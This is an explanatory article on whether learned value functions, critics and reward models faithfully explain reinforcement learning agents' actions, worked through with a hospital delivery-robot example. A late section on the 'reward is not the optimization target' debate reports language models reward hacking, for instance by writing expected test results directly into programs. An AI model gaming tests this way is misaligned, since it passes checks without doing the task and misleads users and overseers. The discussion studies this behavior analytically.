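# Reading a learned value function as an explanation of an agent's behavior

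## Value functions, critics, reward models and faithful explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such agents have mastered Go and Atari games and can control robots, and developers use the same methods to shape how language models answer. A trained agent is usually a large neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it took one action rather than another. Many agents also contain a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Because these estimates resemble reasons, one proposal in explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make such agents understandable, is to read them as the agent's reasons for acting. The proposal is ambiguous because an estimate can predict reward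 well without having influenced the action.

### States, rewards and values

A hospital delivery robot carrying a parcel reaches a junction, where it can take a short, icy ramp or a long, dry corridor. The robot's *state*, s, is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, including its location, its battery level and the amount of ice on the ramp. Driving up the ramp and entering the corridor are *actions*, a. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, r, which is a single number. The designers define the task by choosing the rewards. Here they might give points for delivering the parcel and subtract points for every move and for a fall. The robot's *policy*, or actor, maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions, written π(a|s).

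An agent that chased only the next reward would never accept a cost now for a gain later. What it tries to maximize is therefore the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With a low γ of 0.5, for example, a reward of 8 on the third step counts for 2 at the first step. A factor near 1 makes the agent farsighted.

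The return is uncertain because of the ice and any randomness in the policy, so we use its average, the expected return. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent goes on following its policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy, so the same junction is worth less to a robot that steers badly later on. The *action gap* is the difference in Q between the best action and the next best. In the delivery robot example, Q is 4 for the ramp and 3 for the corridor, so the action gap is 1.

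These numbers hang together. The value of an action must equal the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

In the upper line, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In the lower line, the sum runs over actions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) writes the two as one equation with V on both sides, the usual form of the *Bellman equation*. Suppose the robot loses 1 point with every move. The corridor always leads to a state worth 8, so its value is −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3. The ramp leads nine times in ten to a state worth 12, where the robot is safely at the top, and one time in ten to a state worth −8, where the robot is on its side. The average value of the next state is therefore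 10, and the ramp's value is −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4.

The *advantage* compares an action's value with the policy's average value in the same state: A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If the robot takes the ramp three times in four, the junction's value is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75. The ramp's advantage is then 0.25 and the corridor's is −0.75.

### Critics and reward models

All of this describes exact values, which an agent in a realistic setting does not have. It has estimates, and the Bellman equation also supplies a way of learning them. After each step the algorithm compares the old estimate with the reward that arrived plus the discounted estimate for the new state, and moves the old estimate part of the way. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule for Q-learning, a standard algorithm, as

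Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the actions open to the agent in the new state. Let α be 0.1 and let the robot slip. It has paid 1 point and landed in a state worth −8, so the target is −1 + 0.5 × (−8) = −5, and the estimate for the ramp drops from 4 to 3.1. A second slip in a row takes it to 2.29, below the corridor, although the ramp's true value has not moved. The difference between a learned value and the true expected return of the policy is the *value error*.

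A *critic* is a learned estimate of V or Q that is used to train a policy. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the common arrangement, in which the actor picks actions, the critic estimates state values, and the resulting advantages guide the actor's updates. Some agents use such estimates when choosing actions, while others use them only during training.

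A critic is easy to confuse with a *reward model* because both are networks that output a number. Reward models come from language model training, where no environment supplies a reward for a good answer. People or other AI systems compare answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their preferences to score an answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward higher scores. The language model is the policy here, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and the next piece of text is the action. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model estimates how good a whole answer is, while a value function estimates how much reward remains from the current point. The critic therefore predicts, partway through an answer, the score still to come. It also learns from the current policy's attempts, so its training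 targets change whenever the policy changes.

The distinction between reward models and value functions is not always sharp. Lambert points out that some reward models predict, at every token, whether the answer will end up correct, which makes them close to a value function without discounting. A language model also need not have a critic, which matters more for anyone hoping to explain its behavior by its values. PPO, the algorithm most closely tied to the early chat models, trains a value function alongside the policy, but simpler algorithms leave it out, which saves memory.

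### What "4 is more than 3" explains

A visitor who asks why the robot took the ramp might be told that the ramp's estimated value was 4 and the corridor's was 3. If the robot computes both estimates and takes the action with the larger one, this answer is correct and somewhat informative. It names the alternative and gives the margin. It also implies that the robot would have taken the corridor if the ramp's estimate had been 2, which can be tested.

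The visitor will probably still be unsatisfied. The 4 is an average over a likely quick run and an unlikely fall, but a dry ramp that led for certain to a state worth 10 would have the same value, so the visitor can't tell the two cases apart from the number. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that recovering an agent's expected future states from its Q-function is an ill-posed problem, because the values do not determine those states. The proof uses Q-learning, but the reasoning applies to any value-based agent. The paper's remedy is to learn the expected states alongside the values during training. The visitor also can't tell from comparing 4 with 3 which kinds of reward make up the 4, whether the estimate responds to the ice or only to the length of the route, or how training produced it. The answer would also be the same if the estimate were wrong and the ramp were really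 worth 1.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation that misrepresents how an agent decides is worse than a thin one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that research on language-processing systems had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's decision. "The robot took the ramp because the ramp is shorter" is highly plausible. If the policy actually heads for whichever opening is brighter, the statement is false, and its plausibility makes people more likely to believe it. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

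People's ratings of an explanation will not reveal whether it is faithful, because people who need the explanation can't already see how the model works. Better task performance with the explanation will not reveal this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the highlights that look sensible and their results improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

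They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it will diverge from the model somewhere, and what matters is how far one can rely on it for a given model and range of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses these definitions and the graded view, and maintains that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. Under the paper's account of causal explanation, the check is whether altering the state that the explanation cites would change the behavior as the explanation implies. In the robot example, this means overwriting the 4 with a 2 and watching where the robot goes.

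Researchers produce a *post-hoc* explanation after training, typically for an agent whose inner workings are not readable. Often the explanation is a *surrogate explainer*, a simpler model such as a decision tree that they fit to imitate the agent and then read in its place. They usually judge a surrogate by its *fidelity*, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the agent. A surrogate can have high fidelity and still work quite differently from the agent. A tree that sends the robot up the ramp whenever the battery is low could match every trip in the log, even if the robot responds to the time of day, which happens to go with battery level. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy". *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The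 Atari Domain* (2021) obtained accurate decision trees for game-playing agents but faced the same problem, since there is no direct way to match a tree's decision nodes against a network's weights. It tested the match indirectly by scrambling the features that mattered most to the tree, and found that the agent's behavior changed as well.

The value function belongs to the trained system, whereas a surrogate is added later and the agent never uses it. This creates at most a presumption that the value function is better evidence of why the agent acted. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers took the weights as ready-made explanations until later work cast doubt on them. A critic is open to the same doubt, because it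 can be part of the trained system without the actor ever using it to choose an action.

### Predicting reward, causing the action, helping people

Much of the confusion over value-based explanation comes from using evidence for one claim to support a different one. Whether the value predicts reward, whether it causes the action, and whether seeing it helps people understand the agent are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

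Prediction is the easiest to test, at least in simulation. An evaluator can start the robot at the junction many times, send it up the ramp, let the policy run from there and average the returns. If the learned value is right, this *Monte Carlo estimate* will be near 4. The test doesn't show how the robot chose the ramp. Suppose the robot follows a fixed list of routes, and an engineer has trained a separate network to forecast its returns. The forecasts of 4 and 3 could be perfect even though the robot would take the ramp without them.

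A value estimate can cause an action even when the estimate is wrong. If the robot takes the action with the larger estimate, and the ramp is actually worth 1, then "it took the ramp because its estimate for the ramp was 4" is a faithful explanation of a mistake. Anyone trying to repair the robot would want that explanation. It would be false to say that the robot took the ramp because the ramp was better.

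Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, similarly distinguish between an agent's behavior, the outcomes of that behavior and the predictions of those outcomes, and find that earlier work often conflated them. A value function is a prediction, which can be compared with outcomes to test its accuracy or with behavior to test its causal role. Their earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), shows how easily predictions and outcomes can be confused. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among its contributors, can be used to divide a value estimate among the agent's inputs. The resulting shares show how much each input contributes to the prediction, not how much it helps the agent perform, and they assume that the agent will see all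 of its inputs when it acts.

Only a study with people can measure whether an explanation helps them understand an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gave participants different explanations of a game-playing agent, including Q-values split by type of reward and maps of the inputs that mattered most, and examined how well they could predict its next move and describe how it worked. Parts of the Q-value reflected an expectation of penalties for attacking friendly units, one of the subtler patterns to notice, which the researchers called paranoia. They traced it to the learning algorithm, which learns while it explores, and judged that it could be a kind of bug in the value estimates. Noticing this pattern helped a participant understand the agent better, even though the value was arguably wrong as a forecast.

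Value-based explanation has a modest place in surveys of the field, which divide the field in different ways. Milani and colleagues put readable views of Q under reward decomposition, a category with four of the 49 papers in their sample. Qing and colleagues make reward one of four targets of explanation, along with the agent's model, the state and the task. Cheng and colleagues sort methods by features, states, training data and models, with no separate class for value-based explanation. In a survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières counts 10 works that explain an action by the reward the agent is seeking, eight of them by splitting that reward into types, and 34 that fit a surrogate to the policy. There is little evidence on which approach does better. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with another method's, and 55 report a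 user study.

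## How a value function enters an agent's choice of action

Whether a learned value causes an action depends mainly on the agent's design. Some agents compare values every time they act, while others would behave the same if an engineer deleted the value network after training. To find out which kind the trained delivery robot is, an engineer can freeze its networks and swap the learned values of the two routes at the junction, so that the ramp now has a 3 and the corridor a 4. If the robot switches to the corridor, the values were determining its choice. If an agent estimates the values of states rather than actions, the engineer instead swaps the values of the states that the two routes lead to.

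The swap detects only whether the values influence the agent at the moment it acts. Values that no longer affect its actions may still have shaped the policy during training, so it also helps to ask what would happen if training resumed with the swapped values.

### Taking the action with the highest value

The value function determines the choice of action most directly in the deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network reads the last four screen images and outputs one Q-value for each available action (4 to 18, depending on the game). It has no separate policy network. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent selects the action with the largest Q-value, except when it explores by acting at random, which it does with a small probability ε.

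Swapping the values therefore redirects the robot immediately. With ε at 0.1, the level Mnih and colleagues kept after the first million frames of training, the robot would take the ramp on 95% of visits before the swap and 5% after it. "It took the ramp because the ramp's estimate was higher" faithfully explains this robot's choice.

Only the ranking of the values affects the agent's choice, so they explain less than they seem to. Adding 100 to both values, or doubling both, wouldn't change any choice. The values may also be in unfamiliar units. For example, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training so that they could use the same learning rate across games with very different scores. The resulting Q-values determine what the agent does, but they don't predict its score, and the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small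 ones.

### Searching ahead with a value network

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, also uses values when it acts, but it averages many of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its network, which has two outputs: a probability for each move, and an estimate v of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations and builds a tree of the positions they reach. Each simulation ends when it reaches a new position. The network scores that position, and the program adds the score to a running total W for each move along the path. In the notation of *Diversifying AI* (2023), the value of move a in position s is Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a), where N is the number of simulations that went through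 that move.

At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where P is the network's probability for the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position so far, and c is a constant. As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, the rule draws the search toward moves with high values, high prior probabilities and few visits. When the search ends, the program chooses by visit count, and in matches it plays the most visited move.

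Suppose the delivery robot plans this way, with c set to 1. Its network gives the ramp a prior probability of 0.75 and the corridor 0.25, and their rescaled values are 0.4 and 0.3. After the swap, every simulation through the ramp returns 0.3 and every one through the corridor returns 0.4. A search of 25 simulations still sends about 16 of them through the ramp, so the robot takes the ramp. A search of 400 sends about 274 through the corridor, so the robot changes route. The values affect both searches, but in the short one they carry too little weight to overturn the prior. An agent that plans by search may therefore fail to switch just because it searched too briefly.

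The test is harder to apply to real searches. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second in chess and had a minute for each move in its matches, so each choice rested on millions of evaluations, and swapping any two of them would probably not have changed the move. An experimenter would have to swap the values of all the positions below one move with those below another. A faithful explanation likewise has to cite average values, along with the lines of play that contributed most to them. However, unlike a Q-value alone, the search tree records which future positions the estimates came from.

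AlphaZero's value estimates also affect its moves indirectly, through training. Silver and colleagues trained the move probabilities to match the visit counts of the program's own searches. The prior P therefore reflects value estimates from earlier in training, and replacing the current values does not remove their influence.

### Training a policy toward the values

A DQN has to compare every available action, which is impractical when the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. In such tasks a separate policy network usually does the choosing, and the values only train it. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe a widely used method of this type, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably as well as for succeeding. Each update moves the policy toward

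π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature α sets how much unpredictability is worth relative to reward. With α at 1, values of 4 and 3 give the ramp a probability of 73%. With α at 0.25 the figure is 98%, and as α approaches zero the policy comes to take the best action every time, like a DQN without exploration.

If an engineer swaps the two values after training, the robot still takes the ramp 73% of the time, because the policy network computes its probabilities without using the Q-network. If training then resumes with the swapped values held fixed, the ramp's probability falls toward 27%. The values therefore explain the robot's preference for the ramp only through their effect on the policy during training.

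The Q-values can still describe the agent's choice accurately. Under the formula, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values divided by α. Anyone with access to both the policy and value networks can check this in each state. At the junction, the robot takes the ramp with probability 0.73 and the other route with probability 0.27. The logarithm of that ratio is about 1, which matches the difference in Q-values divided by α. If the policy took the ramp only half the time, the logarithm would be 0, and the Q-values would no longer describe the robot's preference.

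In practice, the policy and the Q-function are likely to disagree somewhat. Training alternates between the two networks and never runs either to convergence. The policy also has a restricted form, often a bell curve over actions. If the robot can pass a post equally well on the left or the right, the Q-function has two peaks, and a single bell curve will typically settle on one of them. The robot would then nearly always pass on, say, the left, even though the Q-function has the same value for both sides.

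Haarnoja and colleagues also include the bonus for unpredictability in the value of a state, so with α at 1 the junction is worth 4.31, more than either route. The routes average 3.73, and the remaining 0.58 is the bonus. Reading 4.31 as expected reward would therefore be wrong, even if the critic had learned its target perfectly.

### Critics that only help with training

In PPO, the value function influences actions even less directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, uses a learned V(s) to estimate advantages. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. The policy never receives the value as an input, so changing the values or deleting the critic after training doesn't affect a PPO robot's actions.

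The policy and the critic may share network layers. Training the critic then changes features that the policy also uses, and editing a shared layer can change both the value and the action. Replacing only the critic's output still has no effect on the action.

Even a perfectly accurate V would not answer the visitor who asks why the robot took the ramp. V(s) has no action in it. The junction's value is 3.75 whichever way the robot turns, so it can't favor the ramp over the corridor. What V can supply is a comparison after the fact, the temporal-difference error:

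δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

After a safe climb, the error δ is −1 + 0.5 × 12 − 3.75 = 1.25. After a slip, it is −1 + 0.5 × (−8) − 3.75 = −8.75. With nine safe climbs for every slip, the average error is 0.25, which is the ramp's advantage. *Subjective functions* (2025) states the general rule that an action's advantage is the expected value of this error. A single error depends on both the quality of the choice and luck, so a visitor who saw only the −8.75 would wrongly conclude that the ramp was a terrible choice.

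Comparing the ramp with the untried corridor requires knowing where each action leads, looking up V for those states and adding the immediate reward. AlphaZero can do this because it has the rules of the game. An analyst with a simulator can do it for a PPO robot and may get the ranking right, but the robot never made that comparison.

### Baseline invariance

The critic's influence on a policy can be weak even during training. In the basic policy-gradient method, on which PPO builds, the expected change to the policy's weights is proportional to

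E[ ∇ log π(a|s) × (G − b(s)) ]

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely, and G is the return that followed the action. The *baseline* b(s) is a number that depends only on the state, and the critic's V(s) usually fills this role. The baseline's contribution to the expected update is

E[ ∇ log π(a|s) × b(s) ] = b(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s)

= b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s)

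= b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s)

= b(s) ∇1 = 0

The second line holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. The sum in the third line is the total probability of all actions, which is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

The junction shows how this works in numbers. Let the robot's policy have a single weight, and let that weight currently give the ramp a probability of 0.75. Then ∇ log π is 0.25 for the ramp and −0.75 for the corridor. With average returns of 4 and 3, three different baselines give these updates:

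| Baseline b | Update after taking the ramp | Update after taking the corridor | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2.25 | 0.1875 |
| 3.75 (the correct value) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 100 | −24 | 72.75 | 0.1875 |

All three baselines give the same average update toward the ramp. An engineer could replace the critic with the robot's battery level without changing the expected update. The direction in which the policy moved came from the sampled returns, so the critic's values need not contain any reason for it.

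RLOO and GRPO, two algorithms for training language models, use no critic, so there is no value function to read after training. RLOO, as Lambert describes it, generates several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the action. GRPO, a popular related algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group.

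Invariance applies to the expected update, but a real training run uses sampled updates. With a baseline of 100, each update is either −24 or 72.75, while the expected update is only 0.1875, so the robot would need an enormous number of trips to average out the noise. A good critic reduces this noise, so it affects how quickly the policy learns and possibly which policy a finite run ends with. PPO's clipping also depends on the baseline. It cancels an update once an action's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, and that direction depends on the sign of the advantage, which the baseline can flip. For PPO, the invariance is therefore exact only at the first step on each batch of data, before any probabilities have moved.

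### How a critic's errors reach the policy

Full returns are noisy because they include all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Most PPO implementations therefore replace part of the return with the critic's estimate, a technique called *bootstrapping*. In the one-step version, the temporal-difference error δ is the advantage estimate.

The term −V(s) in δ is an ordinary baseline, so its errors cancel as before, but errors in V(s′) do not because the next state depends on the action. Suppose the critic assigns the far end of the corridor a value of 12 when it is worth 8. The corridor then appears to be worth −1 + 0.5 × 12 = 5, against 4 for the ramp. The average update changes from 0.1875 to −0.1875, so training pushes the robot toward the worse route. With full returns, the same error would not have changed the average update.

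*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced a dial between these extremes, which PPO implementations generally use. It adds up later temporal-difference errors with shrinking weights:

Â = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 this is the one-step estimate, which is unbiased only if the critic is exactly right. At λ = 1 the critic's later forecasts cancel one another, leaving the full return minus a baseline, so the critic's accuracy stops mattering on average but the noise is at its highest. Between the two, write e(s) for the critic's error in state s. Substituting it into the sum shows that the advantage estimate is off by

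−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) [ e(sₜ₊₁) + γλ e(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)² e(sₜ₊₃) + … ]

The first term is harmless for the reason already given. The other terms can bias the policy, but only if the errors differ between the states that different actions lead to. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on the later errors add up to about 0.83 over a long episode. If the critic overrated every state beyond the corridor by 4, training would overrate the corridor by about 3.3.

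Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, prove bounds for PPO in which, again, the error in the current state's value cancels and the critic's contribution to the bias vanishes at λ = 1. They also analyze how the policy affects the critic, since each change to the policy moves the critic's target. Their guarantees rest on assumptions that PPO with large neural networks may not satisfy, but the cancellation is simple algebra and does not depend on them.

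A PPO critic can therefore cause a policy's habits, including its bad ones, but the version of the critic that caused a habit may no longer exist. Early in training, the critic might have overestimated the value of the corridor, so the robot learned to go that way. The critic's estimate might later have been corrected without the robot ever trying the ramp often enough to change back. Reading the final critic would then suggest that the robot should prefer the ramp. Tracing the habit to its source would require saved copies of the critic from throughout training. Researchers have measured how large critics' errors are in practice.

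### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning agents don't necessarily try to maximize reward, although people often describe them that way. If they always did, a value function would be a natural account of their motives. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens its routines for spotting trash and picking it up. None of those routines has to represent reward, so the trained robot may be disposed to put trash away without being disposed to seek reward.

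Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The usual argument for expecting such agents is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favors pursuing reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet humans do not generally aim to maximize their genetic fitness. In experiments with the game CoinRun, policies have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied reward.

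In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Within that scope, the central point is sound. Nothing in these methods requires the policy to contain an estimate of reward, and PPO's critic is separate from the policy. The argument shows only that reinforcement learning does not guarantee a policy that pursues reward, so some trained policies may still pursue it.

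In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the outcome is nevertheless likely because, once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Training should therefore gradually favor pursuing reward. This depends on reward and task completion diverging during training, since otherwise both policies score the same. Christiano considers perfect agreement between reward and task completion an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that an agent might learn to pursue the task early, while the two still coincide, and then avoid the situations that would train it to pursue reward instead. They disagree largely about how early and how often reward and task completion diverge, which will vary between training setups.

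Another reply is that a simple algorithm can produce a policy that tracks reward on its own. In the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern imagines two networks that choose between a left and a right lever, only one of which gives reward. A network with no inputs learns to pull left and keeps pulling left after the reward moves to the right lever. A network with memory, which also receives the history of its rewards, pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, although its weights are frozen. Policy-gradient training can produce both networks, but it would not have favored learning to switch if the reward had never moved during training.

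Gwern's example shows that a policy can contain something like a value estimate, but it doesn't show that the critic explains the policy's choices. Whatever estimate lets the second network switch levers is in the policy's own activations. To explain the network's choices by its values, a researcher would have to find that estimate and make the swap there. The critic that helped train the network may hold similar numbers, but overwriting them would not change which lever the network chooses.

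The case against Turner is clearest for agents that choose by value, because value estimates are built into how they choose. Another answer in the same discussion cites AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, whose search favored moves with a higher average value, computed from a value network's predictions and the results of completed simulated games. The answer also cites best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates several responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Swapping the scores of the two best responses would change which one the user sees, whereas changing the scores after training would not affect the answers of a language model that was only trained against the reward model.

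Even DQN and AlphaZero need not be reward optimizers in Turner's sense. A DQN chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so it will miss out on real reward if a wrong estimate favors a worse action. Choosing actions by value also doesn't imply that a system is disposed to tamper with its reward signal. Explaining a single action by the learned values requires only the weaker claim that those values were used in choosing it, which is true of both systems.

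It is harder to tell whether language models seek reward. In a follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws an earlier argument that agents could not learn to seek reward early in training because they would not yet know what it was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner still distinguishes seeking the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, and classifies nearly all the cases known by 2025 as unintended ways to score well. One reader replied that some models seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what the user intended. Turner concedes that there is no reliable way to test why a model acted as it did, since different motives can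 produce the same behavior.

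## Splitting a value by type of reward or by team member

Even when a robot does choose a route by comparing values, totals of 4 and 3 don't show what it stands to gain or lose on each route. Designers usually build a reward by adding up separate terms, such as points for a delivery and penalties for damage, and an agent can learn a value for each term instead of a single total. A team's value can also be a sum, with one part for each member. In both cases, the parts can add up to the right total even when individual parts are wrong or mean very little.

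### Reward types and difference explanations

*Reward decomposition* splits the reward into named types c that add up to the total:

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)

The return is itself a sum of rewards, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The action value therefore splits in the same way:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Q_c(s,a) is the expected discounted reward of type c from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The second equation holds only if every Q_c uses the same policy and discount factor.

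Suppose the delivery robot's designers distinguish delivery, damage and energy, and the values at the junction are:

| Type | Ramp | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Damage | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Energy | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, call the last column a reward difference explanation. For a chosen action a and an alternative b, it lists Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b) for each reward type c. Positive entries favor a, negative entries favor b, and the entries sum to the difference between the two actions' values. For the visitor who asked about the ramp, the column shows that the ramp gains 3 on delivery, loses 3 to expected damage, and has the higher value because it saves energy.

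If the robot adds up the three parts and takes the route with the larger total, an engineer can apply the swap test to each part separately. Changing the ramp's damage value from −3 to −5 lowers the ramp's total to 2 and sends the robot down the corridor. The difference explanation is therefore faithful for this robot, even if −3 is a poor forecast of the damage.

Juozapaitis and colleagues used such explanations to examine an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The reward included a bonus for landing safely, a penalty for crashing, and smaller "shaping" rewards that guide training, for example by favoring low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash ought to matter most, the agent preferred to fire its main engine because of the rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty hardly mattered there or at most other decision points. The agent landed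 well, so the designers would not have noticed this from its score or its total value.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

Some rewards have ten or more types, and a list of ten differences is hard to read. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) proposes reporting only a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than the total size of the negative differences.

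For the ramp, the disadvantage d is 3. The delivery advantage is also 3, so delivery alone is not sufficient because it does not exceed d. Adding the energy advantage brings the sum to 4, so the explanation is that the gains in delivery and energy together outweigh the expected damage.

Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second set to show why every advantage on the list is needed. It is the smallest group of disadvantages whose total size is greater than v, the sum of the listed advantages without the smallest one. In the robot's case, v is 4 − 1 = 3 and the damage is also 3, so no group qualifies. This happens only when v equals d, the total size of all the disadvantages. The sum v can't be greater than d, because then the list would have been sufficient without its smallest advantage, and if v is less than d, the disadvantages together exceed it. If the damage value were −3.5, for instance,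 the ramp would still have the higher value, and damage would be the reason that energy is needed.

Learned values will rarely tie exactly, but when they nearly tie, a small change in one estimate can change these explanations. If the estimated delivery advantage were 3.1 instead of 3, delivery alone would be sufficient and the explanation would leave out energy, even though the robot's choice and nearly all of its estimates would be the same.

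Erwig and colleagues tested how short the explanations are in a small grid world where an agent collects fruit and tries to avoid lightning. They used nine reward types, one for lightning and one for each fruit location. When they compared moving right with moving up, four types counted against moving right by a total of 0.20, and the three largest advantages outweighed them with a total of 0.22. For the vast majority of action pairs, a single type was enough. This result is encouraging, but eight of the nine types were for fruit, and rewards with more varied conflicts may need longer lists.

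### Learning the parts

To learn the parts, the agent needs to receive a separate reward r_c for each type after every step. It can then update each part with a rule like the one for the total:

Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α ( r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′) − Q_c(s,a) )

The crucial choice is a′, the action that the update assumes the agent will take next.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each type of reward its own learner and had a central arbitrator pick the action with the highest total value across learners. The combined agent reaches an optimal policy if the learners use SARSA, which updates values using the action the agent actually takes next, but behaves suboptimally if each learner runs Q-learning on its own values.

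Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) nevertheless chose separate Q-learning in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, because they wanted fast learning rather than explanations. Their network, HRA, has one output head per reward type, and each head's update uses the best action for that head as a′. Each head has an easy task because the value of a single piece of fruit depends on little more than where the agent and the fruit are. HRA scored above human level on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledge that the sum of the heads is not the true optimal value and that acting on it is generally not optimal.

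### When each part assumes its own favorite action

HRA's shortcut fails when the best next action for one part is a bad one for another. Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel for the pharmacy in one wing and a sample for the laboratory in the opposite wing. Either delivery earns 1 point and ends the robot's shift, so the junction is worth 1.

Under HRA, the pharmacy part's updates assume that the robot will turn toward the pharmacy, and the laboratory part's updates assume that it will turn toward the laboratory. Each part learns a value of 1 for the junction, and the two add up to 2. Each value is correct for a robot that serves only that destination, but neither describes the actual robot. In general, the sum of the parts' best outcomes is at least as large as the best total from any single action, and it is larger whenever the parts favor different actions.

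The error can also change what the robot does. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a choice like this one with a third option, staying put. Waiting earns nothing now but leads back to a junction that seems to be worth 2, so if γ is 0.9, waiting appears to be worth 1.8. Making a delivery is worth 1, so the robot waits, faces the same comparison, and waits again. With two equal rewards, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5. Breaking ties at random would not free the robot, because waiting is not tied with making a delivery.

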